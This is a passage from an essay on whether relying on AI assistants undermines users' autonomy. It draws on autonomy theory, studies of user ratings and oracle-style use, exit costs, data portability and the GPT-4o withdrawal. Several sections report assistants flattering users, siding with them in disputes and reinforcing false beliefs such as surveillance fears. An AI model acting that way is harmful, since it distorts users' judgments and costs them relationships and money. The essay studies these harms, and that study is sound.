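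The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that Pettit's view makes freedom impossible, because any large enough group of neighbours could band together against a person. Pettit can answer that power dominates only if the people subject to it don't control it, and that laws and courts can provide enough control. Patients depend heavily on doctors without being dominated by them, because regulators and courts limit what doctors can do. Domination is therefore a weaker objection to deference than it first appears, since governments could greatly reduce domination without asking users to defer less.

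### A life of correct answers

An assistant might make its users' lives less their own even if the company offering it had no power to interfere. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, describes a dilemma in which people who refuse AI help may be unable to cope with an increasingly complicated world, while people who accept it may be steered by priorities that come from elsewhere, in a kind of "autocomplete for life". He defines autonomy as ownership of one's judgments about what is true and what to do.

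He compares AI advice to the *nudge*, a change in how someone presents a choice that leaves all the options open. An employer nudges its staff, for example, by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out. Defenders such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that every choice has to come in some form, so it may as well be a helpful one. Koralus agrees that nobody can examine every choice, and that defaults aren't objectionable in themselves. His main objections are to nudging on the scale that AI would allow:

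- A pension form frames one decision, whereas an assistant could frame almost all of them.
- If everyone sees the same warning label on a sugary drink, people can argue about it publicly. If each person gets a different private nudge, they have nothing in common to object to.
- People discover what they value partly by making decisions, so an assistant that frames enough of them could shape the standards by which its users judge its advice.

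The last of these is the hardest to answer, because it applies even when the advice is accurate. An assistant might give a woman career advice that suits her values exactly, after years of helping to form those values. It's unclear how large the effect would be. Koralus himself notes that some researchers found no evidence that ordinary nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Conversations with an assistant may influence people more than a pension form does, but the research on nudges doesn't show that.

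Koralus thinks a judgment can be someone's own even if they had help reaching it. If a question changes someone's mind, the new view belongs to her whether the question came from Socrates, a friend or a machine. The test is roughly whether her view would survive the questions she ought to be able to answer, a condition he calls *erotetic equilibrium*. She needn't have considered all of them. Similarly, someone who has stocked their fridge carefully can eat whatever is in it without much thought and still have what they would have chosen after thinking about it.

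A person who carefully chooses a good assistant could follow much of its advice without examining it and still own her judgments. This argument is weaker for commercial assistants, because the company shapes the assistant's advice and can change it after she has made her choice.

Koralus wants assistants to act like good philosophy tutors, who make sure that students consider the main questions and then let them reach their own conclusions. Often a student can't tell what the tutor thinks. This would frustrate someone who only wants to know how many tablets to take, but it seems much better suited to someone choosing a career.

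Bracker and van Woudenberg focus on epistemic autonomy, which concerns beliefs. They count among its features working things out for oneself, trusting others for good reasons, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own competences, and believing conscientiously. A user who defers exactly as much as an assistant's accuracy warrants would do well on trust and conscientiousness but less well on working things out, so her autonomy would be lower than it could be but far from minimal. They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent while keeping an illusion of competence. The programmer would be an example if she wrongly believed she could still write the code herself.

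Accurate advice can make a loss of authorship worse. The clearest case is people who send a partner an assistant's messages word for word. If the assistant judges every message perfectly and the partner responds just as the sender hoped, the partner is growing fond of a wit and patience that the sender may not have. If the messages were worse, the partner might have noticed that the sender didn't write them.

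### Facts, values and the provider's power

When the assistant is accurate, the main remaining argument against relying on it for facts is the argument from understanding, and Hardwig's reply is good enough for most people on most subjects. The reply fails mainly for people such as the programmer, whose work others trust because they assume she understands it. The arguments about moral deference and authorship apply mostly to choices that involve values. They don't rule out asking for advice, but they give people a reason to adopt or reject the assistant's reasons instead of continuing to rely on its verdicts. Domination concerns both facts and values, but it is a complaint about the provider, since even an ideally thoughtful user would be subject to a company that could change her assistant at will.

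## Whether the user would endorse the reliance on reflection

A person can depend on doctors to explain an irregular heartbeat, as Hardwig did, without wanting to study cardiology. Someone else might find that ignorance hard to bear. One way to deal with such differences is to let users decide which kinds of dependence they can accept, and Anthropic does roughly this in Claude's constitution. The constitution accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it.

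Anthropic makes exceptions for people who have said that they want to improve their own abilities, and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in the person's interest. The second exception uses a different standard, because people sometimes endorse things that are bad for them. Anthropic doesn't explain what Claude should do when a user's considered view conflicts with their interests. But it warns Claude against making too many assumptions about what users "really" want, which suggests that the user's own view should usually take priority.

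*Reflective endorsement* means approving of one's own reliance after considering it with adequate information and time. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether such approval makes a person's conduct her own.

### Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in caring about which desires move them. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of that craving is a second-order desire. Frankfurt described an unwilling drug addict, who hates his craving and feels that it moves him against his will, and a willing addict, who is glad of his craving and wouldn't change it. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug freely, although his will isn't free, because the craving would have won whether he approved of it or not.

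A woman who keeps asking an assistant how to answer her sister's messages, and wishes she didn't, resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. If she is glad of the help, then on his account her reliance is her own.

The usual objection is that a second-order desire may be as unexamined as a first-order one. If approval makes a desire someone's own, then the approval seems to need approval too, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two ways out. On structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how her attitudes fit together now. Procedural accounts, such as those of Gerald Dworkin and John Christman, add a condition about how she came to have them. Frankfurt later argued that a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning roughly that she has no urge to change it. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) replies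 that satisfaction may merely happen to someone, so we also need to know how she came to be satisfied. This is especially relevant to assistants, because companies train them partly to satisfy people.

In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Dworkin required the process of identifying with one's motives to meet certain conditions, a view he developed in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). The main condition, *procedural independence*, excludes influences such as hypnosis and manipulation, which make a person's identification with a motive "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice's *Personal Autonomy*, 1999). It doesn't exclude all influence or all loss of liberty. Odysseus told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang, and Dworkin thought this respected his autonomy because he had wanted it. Vice argues that a person can meet Dworkin's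 conditions and still lack autonomy.

Christman's version, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), gives more weight to history. Roughly, an attitude is a person's own if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after thinking, on various occasions and without distortion, about how she came to have it. Suppose a man asks an assistant to judge every argument with his wife, and later learns that he formed the habit because the assistant nearly always sided with him. By Christman's standard, the habit is his own unless the discovery appals him and he can't accept the habit as part of his life.

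### Turning the idea into a procedure

Together, these accounts suggest a way to find out whether a user endorses her reliance:

1. Describe it to her accurately, including what she hands over, how often, and how much is at stake.
2. Tell her what it costs and what she gains, including how often the assistant is wrong, what she may be forgetting how to do, and who profits.
3. Tell her how the habit began, including any part that flattery or default settings played.
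4. Ask her when she isn't tired, hurried or in the middle of the problem. Ask again later, once she has seen some results.
5. Count the answer as a yes if, knowing all this, she accepts the reliance as her own.

Whether a user endorses her reliance can depend on when she is asked, so a single answer can mislead. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, argues that procedural accounts of autonomy work once they consider the past, present and future in which a person makes a choice. A user who has just met a deadline with an assistant's help is a poor judge of whether she wants to meet every deadline that way.

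The fifth step could be stricter. Christman requires only that a person not feel alienated, which is weaker than requiring positive approval. The programmer might wish that she still wrote code by hand but not reject the way she works. She would pass Christman's test, but it is less clear that she "would endorse" her reliance in Anthropic's sense. Christman's weaker requirement seems right for most everyday habits, since few people could positively endorse everything they do.

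A user's answer can also differ between one request and all of them together. The programmer might endorse each request for code and still be unhappy about never writing any herself. An assistant that considers only the current request would miss this.

### Thumbs-up and regret

People don't go through five steps before asking for help with an email, so companies look for evidence of what users want that is easier to collect. The easiest to collect are the ratings users give conversations by clicking a button.

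Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For beliefs, value judgments and actions, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that the user had actually made a value judgment or taken an action that wasn't true to their values. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

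The fall in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers identified distorted judgments and actions partly by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will rate it badly. The favourable ratings for false beliefs are stronger evidence. One group of cases included people who came to believe that the police or intelligence services were watching them. Some ended relationships or lost money, and most went on believing. They had time to reflect and had seen some of the results, but they lacked the correct facts. A procedure that skipped the first two steps would count them as endorsing their reliance.

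High ratings don't prove that users wouldn't endorse their reliance if they reflected on it, either. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. The people who rate responses may also be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

Regret is clearest in the scripted messages. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Users who asked for scripts typically accepted them with replies such as "perfect". Many in this group later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is close to what Christman means by alienation, because the users complained that the words weren't theirs.

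Training assistants on approval alone could reward answers that users later reject. Developers use *preference models*, which predict which answers people will prefer, as a training signal. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts chosen to draw out disempowering replies. They then picked the answers that scored highest with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but the share of disempowering answers stayed roughly the same. The prompts were artificial and the software graded the answers inconsistently, but the preference model was clearly not a substitute for users' considered views.

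### What people found in their own records

The procedure starts with an accurate description of the reliance, which users often can't give. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studies how people bring subjective personal questions to large language models. It defines using a model as an *oracle* as treating it as an authority on such a question. Its typology pairs each oracle role with a role that leaves the judgment to the user.

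| What the user wants | Oracle role | Non-oracle role | Oracle share of such requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| To understand themselves or someone else | Interpreter: states what a message or mood means | Contextualizer: offers several possible meanings | Over 90% |
| To judge whether something is right | Evaluator: gives the verdict | Deliberator: sets out considerations and perspectives | Over 90% |
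| To choose what to do | Decision-maker: picks the course of action | Strategist: maps out options | 44–45% |
| To write something | Ghost-writer: decides what to say and writes it | Editor: improves the user's own draft | 52–56% |

The shares in the table come from two public collections: WildChat, from which Cheng and colleagues took 60,376 prompts sent to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and ThoughtTrace, which has 8,526 prompts and responses from 1,058 people in 2026. An AI model sorted the prompts and agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The shares cover only the prompts that fitted one of the eight roles, which were 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts.

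For a third dataset, the researchers asked 52 Americans which roles they used an assistant in, and had them upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which held 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. As a group, they ranked decision-maker fourth and deliberator second, but in their histories decision-maker was the most common role and deliberator was second from last. The oracle role's share rose steadily over the period, and people may not notice a change that slow.

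Participants then saw charts of their own use, with examples from their own prompts. All but one accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" When asked afterwards how their current use of AI compared with their ideal, roughly half (25) said it was about right, 23 said it was too much and 4 too little. Asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely on AI less as an oracle.

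The wording of the charts may have influenced some participants. The researchers avoided mentioning possible harms, but they labelled oracle use "Tell me what to think or do", which few people would be proud of, and the alternative "Help me work it out myself". The typology also classifies requests by their wording, not by what the user does with the answer. Asking whether a manager's criticism was unfair counts as oracle use even if the user treats the reply as one opinion among several. The participants were a select group, since only 52 of the 139 people who qualified finished the study.

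In another part of the research, 200 people compared oracle-style answers with answers that left more to the user. They preferred the oracle-style answers at first, but when the researchers asked which answer would help them "develop their own interpretation", they chose the ones that left more to the user. The wording of the question reversed their preference. However, the second question mentions a goal they may not have had, so it doesn't settle which answer they would endorse on reflection.

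Cheng and colleagues also found an influence on people's habits that users would be unlikely to notice. They analysed 95,405 messages from an earlier three-week study in which 1,015 people chatted with an assistant that was flattering, challenging or balanced. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, but the third step should bring such influences to light, because the assistant's manner helped form the habit.

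When nobody asks the user what she would endorse, the assistant has to guess. In one study, several models judged for each prompt whether the user wanted to work something out herself, to learn, or to get a fast answer. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the fast answer for 49–58% of the prompts, while four smaller open models chose it for at most 8%. Nobody knows what the users really wanted, but the models disagreed too much for all of them to be right.

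### How reflection can mislead

A user may go through every step and still give an answer that shouldn't settle the matter, partly because preferences adapt. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The programmer may once have loved writing code and now call it tedious. Perhaps she has found a better way to work, or perhaps she has stopped wanting what she can no longer do. She might not mind learning how her preference changed, so Christman's condition wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Asking her before she became dependent would help, but her earlier view has no special authority either, since people often come to love things they once dismissed. Her approval would be more convincing if she could still write the code and chose not to.

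In extreme cases, reliance may weaken the judgment that reflection requires. *The Abnegated Self*, a paper about people who transfer their agency to someone or something else, cites a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had lost part of himself and couldn't know it. In less extreme cases, an assistant could shape the standards by which its users judge it, as Koralus warned. Some users do notice, though. Sharma and colleagues found people who told the assistant they couldn't think for themselves.

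Reflection can also go wrong if the assistant takes part in it. A user who wonders whether she relies on her assistant too much may well ask it. If it reassures her because it tends to flatter, her approval comes from the assistant whose influence she is trying to judge, and Dworkin's condition of procedural independence fails. If it tells her to cut back and she simply obeys, she is still deferring to it.

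AI can still help users reflect. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants reflected on charts that an AI model had helped produce, and they could check the charts against examples from their own prompts. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time. Telling a user that she has asked 40 times this month what to say to her sister would give her something to think about. If the assistant only asked whether she was happy with its help, her answer would probably be much the same as her thumbs-up ratings.

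Regret can be mistaken too. A patient may regret a sensible operation because of a rare complication. Many of the people who regretted their scripted messages had just faced rejection or a worse quarrel, and they couldn't know whether their own words would have done better. People whose messages succeeded had less reason to reconsider, although they had relied on the assistant in the same way. Of the complaints, "It wasn't me" is better evidence than "you made me do stupid things" that a user wouldn't endorse the reliance, because someone could say it even after a message had worked.

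### The Deferential Wife

Thomas Hill described a person whose endorsement is sincere and stable but still seems inadequate. His Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She tends not to form interests of her own, and counts any she does form as less important than his. Nobody forces her, and she is happy and proud to serve him. In *Servility and self-respect* (1973), Hill argued that her deference is objectionable even if she sacrifices only her own interests, because she doesn't properly understand or value her own moral rights and so lacks a kind of self-respect.

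In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett explains why no test of endorsement will reliably show that a deferential person lacks autonomy. Her deference may express her deepest values, which she may have acquired through the same kind of upbringing as other people. If autonomy is government by one's true self, she may have it. Garnett resolves this by separating the choice of a way of life from the life chosen. She may choose deference autonomously, but the life she chooses is less autonomous because someone else's will rules her from day to day.

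Garnett defines this kind of deference narrowly. The wife treats her husband's wanting something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. Patients don't treat doctors this way. Garnett imagines a patient who discovers that his doctor has a grudge against him and wants him to take one medicine because it will harm him, though she thinks another would be best. If he still defers to her expertise, he will take the second medicine, because he is deferring to her judgment and not her wishes.

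Most people who follow an assistant's advice are like this patient. A woman who takes its advice about a job does so because she thinks it has judged well what would suit her, and she would probably stop if she learned that a recruitment firm had paid for the advice. However, Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users called the assistant "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said they submitted to it. Some of this was role play, and Anthropic estimates that severe cases of treating the assistant as an authority occur in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Users who mean it resemble the Deferential Wife. They might endorse the arrangement however long they reflected on it, and Garnett would say that they had chosen to be less autonomous.

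Garnett doesn't settle which forms of deferring to judgment threaten autonomy, and most reliance on assistants involves forms he leaves open.

### Answering for one's reliance

Andrea Westlund responds differently to the Deferential Wife. In papers from 2003 and 2009, she argued that autonomy requires a person to be ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. The wife governs herself if she can consider the challenge and explain why she lives as she does, but not if she can only repeat that her husband knows best. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund says that she was never strongly tempted by the idea of a "true" self. She ties having a motive of one's own more closely to being responsible for it. Her view also doesn't rule out any way of life in advance.

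Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011) discuss Westlund's view in a symposium. James Rocha objects that people who have absorbed demeaning values may defend them against any challenge, and would then count as autonomous on her view. Westlund accepts this result. Paul Benson points out that some people can't answer for themselves because they don't see themselves as competent or worthy to do so. That fits a participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues, who explained relying on AI by saying, "I doubt myself a LOT". Christman notes that if the aim is only to make people think through their commitments, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. An assistant could therefore prompt some of this thinking by asking a user why she wants it to decide. But a user can dismiss its question more easily than a friend's, and the assistant may accept a poor answer to please her.

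Westlund's condition is easier to apply than hypothetical endorsement, because friends and partners often challenge people. Suppose a friend asks a woman why she lets an assistant write her messages to her boyfriend. She might say that she freezes when she is upset, that the assistant helps her say what she means, and that she changes anything that sounds wrong. She has then answered for her reliance, even if the friend disagrees. She has not answered for it if she can only say that the assistant told her to wait four hours before replying, or if she asks the assistant for a reply to her friend and sends that, however persuasive it is.

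To endorse relying on an assistant, a user doesn't need to be able to defend everything it tells her. A patient who can't explain why hard exercise raises liver enzymes can still explain why he believes the assistant about it and what would make him see a doctor.

Others doubt that reflection or answerability matters so much. *Answerability*, a chapter on Westlund's view, argues that being able to answer for oneself may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which also depends on a person's circumstances. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* goes further and argues that autonomy consists in acting from one's substantive commitments, and that no procedure of rational reflection confers it. A man might use an assistant to organize his mother's medicines so that he can spend his visits talking to her. His reliance seems to be his own even if he never thinks about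 whether he endorses it.

There is good reason not to require eloquence from users when judging whether they endorse their reliance. A woman with mild dementia may be unable to follow an account of how her habits formed, or to argue with a sceptical relative, but she might still say that the assistant stops her running out of money before the end of the month. That is her own reason, and a relative could check whether it is true.

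## Whether the user can reverse a decision or stop relying

Many people in the study by Cheng and colleagues concluded that they rely on AI too much. People who reach that conclusion can act on it only if they can still cut back without losing more than they are willing to give up.

Reliance can be hard to undo in several ways. A decision may be irreversible, such as having an operation or sending a message that a partner has already read. The user may find it hard to stop using the assistant because her records and working methods depend on it. She may also have relied on it for so long that she no longer knows how to do the work herself, or no longer wants to. Users often have one of these problems without the others. Someone who sends an ex a message written by an assistant can close her account in a minute, but she can't take the message back. A programmer can undo almost any line of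 code and could change assistants next week, but she might need months to get used to writing code unaided.

For single decisions, reversibility mostly affects how sure a user should be before she follows advice. If she can easily undo a mistake, she can check the advice by trying it. An assistant that sends emails or makes payments itself can do something irreversible before she has looked at it, so it helps if she must approve emails before they are sent or can cancel payments within a day.

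### Mill and Hirschman

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should not interfere with choices that affect only the person who makes them. He still thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill respected voluntary choices out of concern for the person's liberty, and because a choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

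Mill thought these reasons applied well beyond slavery, although he accepted that ordinary life requires people to bind themselves in limited ways. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he had already argued that people are usually good judges of their own interests because they judge from experience. Someone who signs a contract lasting decades judges before he has the experience, and can't correct himself when it turns out badly.

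The philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed with Mill about slavery. He thought a person could autonomously give up his freedom for good, and that the better reason for not enforcing the contract is that courts could hardly ever be sure he had signed it voluntarily. An assistant's user is in a much milder position, since she can delete the app. But a man who sells himself knows he is doing it, whereas a user whose reliance becomes hard to end over two years may never have chosen that. Mill's point about evidence also applies to her, because her continued use is evidence that the assistant suits her only if she could stop.

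The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how leaving affects the organisation that people leave. When a firm's quality falls, customers can *exit*, by going elsewhere, or use *voice*, by complaining. Exit costs the firm money, which gives its managers a reason to improve, and the threat of exit makes complaints more effective. Exit works best if only some customers notice the decline. If everybody left at once, the firm would fail before it could recover. The customers who don't notice give it time, and they benefit from the improvement too.

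Exit can also fail, as it did in Hirschman's starting example, the Nigerian railways. They stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and losing their fares hardly affected a publicly funded railway. Exit also achieves little when all the competitors have the same fault, because they only exchange dissatisfied customers. This may be true of flattery, which is common among the leading models.

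Being free to leave protects a user who has misjudged an assistant, even if the provider learns nothing from losing a customer. A user who picks the wrong assistant in January loses only a month if she can leave in February, so she can reasonably choose one on little evidence.

Hirschman's inattentive customers may get less protection with AI assistants than with railways. When a railway repairs its carriages, all its passengers benefit, but an assistant's provider could in principle identify users who are unlikely to leave and give them a cheaper model or more advertisements.

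### What leaving costs

*Exit cost* is what a user would lose or have to rebuild if she stopped relying on an assistant or switched to another. How much each part matters depends on whether she wants to stop or switch.

| Part of the exit cost | Switching to another assistant | Stopping altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory and data | She teaches the new assistant what the old one knew | She needs her records in a form she can use herself |
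| Habits and work built around the tool | She adjusts her prompts, templates and connected software | She reorganises the work |
| Lost skill | Little, because the new assistant does the same work | She relearns the skill or pays someone |
| Emotional attachment | Possibly as much as stopping, if she is attached to one particular assistant | She loses the companion |
| Other people's expectations | Little | Clients, employers or friends must accept slower or different work |

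Companies openly acknowledge that losing stored memory makes it harder to switch assistants when they want a rival's customers. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells readers that they have "spent months teaching another AI how you work". *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that the loss is psychological as well as practical once the memories include intimate disclosures. It predicts that leading firms will therefore keep more of their customers unless people can take their memories with them, but it doesn't measure this effect.

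### How a free exit becomes costly

Suppose a woman who runs a small catering business starts using an assistant. The hours in this table are invented and cover only the work of rebuilding what she would lose.

| Month | What she does | Hours added to switching | Hours added to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks it to word her menus | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Lets it remember her suppliers, prices and clients' tastes | 4 | 4 |
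| 9 | Builds her quotes and invoices around it | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | Stops costing jobs by hand and gets out of practice | 0 | 24 |
| 20 | Promises clients a quote within the hour | 0 | 12 |
| | **Total** | **24** | **60** |

Each step is sensible when she takes it. If the memory feature saves her an hour a week, within a month it has made up for the four hours it would add to leaving, and she doesn't count those hours anyway because she isn't planning to leave. The provider does nothing objectionable either.

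In the first month she would switch to any better rival. By month 20, if she counts the time saved over the next year, a rival would have to save her more than two hours a month to make up for the 24 hours that switching takes. Her provider can therefore let its service fall behind by nearly that much, or raise its price by an equivalent amount, and still keep her. Stopping altogether would take 60 hours, and she would also lose the assistant's help.

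She may not have made a mistake, since two years of quick quotes may be worth far more than 60 hours. But if she only asks whether the next step is worthwhile, she will never consider how hard it has become to leave. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that small instances of disempowerment compound. Someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that partly reflect it, and those circumstances then shape her next decision.

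### What happened when access stopped

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to stop using them for four consecutive working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and an English teacher. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

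Some participants coped by putting off tasks until the four days were over, and some by accepting lower standards, like the student who stopped perfecting the English in her emails to her professor. Many had not realised how much longer their work would take. Participants felt they were burdening other people by asking for help, though two found people more helpful than the models. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt that it was theirs. But one student, who had only ever done coding tasks with ChatGPT, said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

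Other people's expectations mattered too. One participant's professor had told him to use a model to get his paperwork over with, and another participant had come to think that only people who didn't use models were losing out.

The study was small, had no comparison group and selected participants for their dependence. Participants also knew they would have the models back on the fifth day, so it was reasonable for them to put things off, as it wouldn't be for someone leaving for good. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around the tool, rather than as personal failings or lost skill. Four days is probably too short to distinguish between these explanations.

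A ban in Italy affected far more people, making ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their output. Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people had built their work around it. These programmers were more like the caterer in her first few months than in her second year. Anyone determined to use ChatGPT could also try a VPN.

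People's habits were much more established by November 2025, when a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT. Oh and colleagues cite news coverage of how strongly workers had come to rely on it. Such reports can't show how hard it would be to stop using it, because people who lose an assistant for an afternoon can wait for it to come back.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is the clearest evidence on emotional attachment. In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% described a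 personal bond. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user said they had cried all morning.

Few of the posts Lai studied were about moving to another service. Lai explains this with Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. People who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o could not move it elsewhere, so their only option was to protest. Lai compares this with Jaime Banks's earlier study of the closure of the companion app Soulmate. Some of its users recreated their companions on other services, while others mourned a death. Both groups had lost the same app, so how hard it was to leave depended partly on what they thought a companion was.

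Users' protests brought GPT-4o back, but only temporarily. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would end API access to the model that February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the protest movement by theme. About 15% concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company. Others discussed how much notice OpenAI had given and whether the replacements were ready.

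People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, and their distress doesn't prove that GPT-4o was good for them. Some of their attachment may have come from its flattery. Their complaint was also unusual because they wanted to keep using the model. Being free to leave protects a user whose assistant gets worse, but not one whose provider withdraws an assistant she likes.

### Moving to another assistant

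The tools for moving between assistants come largely from companies hoping to attract each other's customers. Anthropic's tool is a prompt that the user pastes into her old assistant, requesting a list of everything it has stored about her, which she then pastes into Claude. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published part of the prompt, which tells the old assistant to use her own words where possible and not to summarise or omit anything. The information Claude receives therefore depends on how fully a competitor's product answers, though she can read the list first.

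Google released a similar tool in March 2026, along with a way to upload whole chat histories. Sanglaji (2026) acknowledged in *Make the switch* that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Neither feature was available at launch in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, yet Europeans have, on paper, one of the strongest rights to such transfers. Article 20 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the personal data they have provided, and to have one company send it directly to another where technically feasible. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that promotes such transfers, noted in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) that companies commonly offer downloads but seldom direct transfers.

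*The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) calls progress on portability "inconsistent and very incomplete". It predicts assistants that act for their users will be harder to move than chat histories, because the personal data that customises them is richer and it is less clear where that data is stored.

Even memory that transfers successfully may work less well in the new system. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested moving an AI agent's stored memories from one model to another. Memories in a fixed, structured format survived well. In a test that also changed how the system searched its memories, searches missed 40% of the time. Keeping the full original history made repairs possible when moving in one direction but not the other. The test covered two models of similar size on scripted tasks, so the figures may not hold for ordinary conversations.

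A California bill, AB 2169, would have required companies to supply a user's data within five business days and, where feasible, to let other assistants receive it directly. According to CalMatters' *AB 2169* (2026), the bill covered what the model had inferred about the user as well as what she had typed. An Assembly committee held the bill back in May 2026. The bill was modeled on Utah's Digital Choice Act, which applies to social media.

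A user who switches assistants may not want to take all her data with her. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes Selective Memory, a tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology that flags sensitive conversations in an exported file so that the user can remove them before uploading it elsewhere. The newsletter points out that the exported file could endanger someone who has to carry it through a checkpoint. Some data may also be unhelpful to the new assistant. If a man is switching because his old assistant always took his side against his wife, its notes about the marriage are probably not worth importing.

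Import tools would help the caterer only a little. They could cut her switching time from 24 hours to about 20, but they wouldn't restore her skill at costing jobs or change what her clients expect. They would help more if her main loss from switching were the assistant's knowledge of her life.

### Insulin, glasses and literacy

Something can be hard to give up without disempowering the people who rely on it. Insulin, glasses and literacy all let people do more, but people with type 1 diabetes die without insulin, and many short-sighted people can't drive without glasses. A fluent reader can't choose to stop recognising words, and would struggle to hold most jobs if she refused to read.

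One explanation is that insulin didn't create the need for insulin. A diabetic who stops taking it is roughly where he would have been without it, whereas someone who gives up an assistant may be less capable than before she started. The explanation also works for glasses, but less well for literacy, since the spread of writing put people who can't read at such a disadvantage. Steroid tablets are a clearer counterexample. Long-term use reduces the body's production of a hormone it needs, so stopping suddenly is dangerous, but doctors are still often right to prescribe them.

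Who controls the supply probably matters more than how hard an assistant is to give up. Nobody owns the alphabet, and a short-sighted person can take her prescription to another optician. For years, though, three companies sold nearly all the insulin in the United States. List prices rose steeply, and some patients rationed their doses. The sellers had power over these patients, who couldn't stop buying insulin and had few other places to get it, though insulin itself hadn't disempowered them. This is close to Pettit's worry about domination. An assistant that is hard to give up is less troubling if users can easily switch to another.

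A harmful dependence can also be easy to leave. The people who sent scripted messages and those who came to believe, with an assistant's encouragement, that the police were watching them could have closed the window at any time, but they saw no reason to. An easy way out protects only people who can tell that something is wrong and are not too anxious or attached to act on it.

A user's ability to stop relying on an assistant affects how much her continued use shows about whether that reliance is good for her, though it doesn't settle the question. If she knows roughly how often the assistant is wrong and could replace it in an afternoon, her continued use is decent evidence that it serves her. If she would lose her job by giving it up, her continued use is weak evidence, and she has more need of auditors and regulators to hold the provider accountable.

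The woman with mild dementia can't easily stop relying on her assistant, and may not notice when she should switch to another. A relative could make switching easier by keeping a list of her regular payments outside the assistant, so that another assistant or a person could take over within a day.

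## Which abilities a user must keep, and the evidence on skill loss

When people stop using an AI assistant, or it makes a mistake, they have to manage with the abilities they still have, called their *retained capacity*. Few people who buy bread could bake a good loaf, and this does them no harm, so a sensible test would require people to keep only the abilities they need.

### Which losses matter

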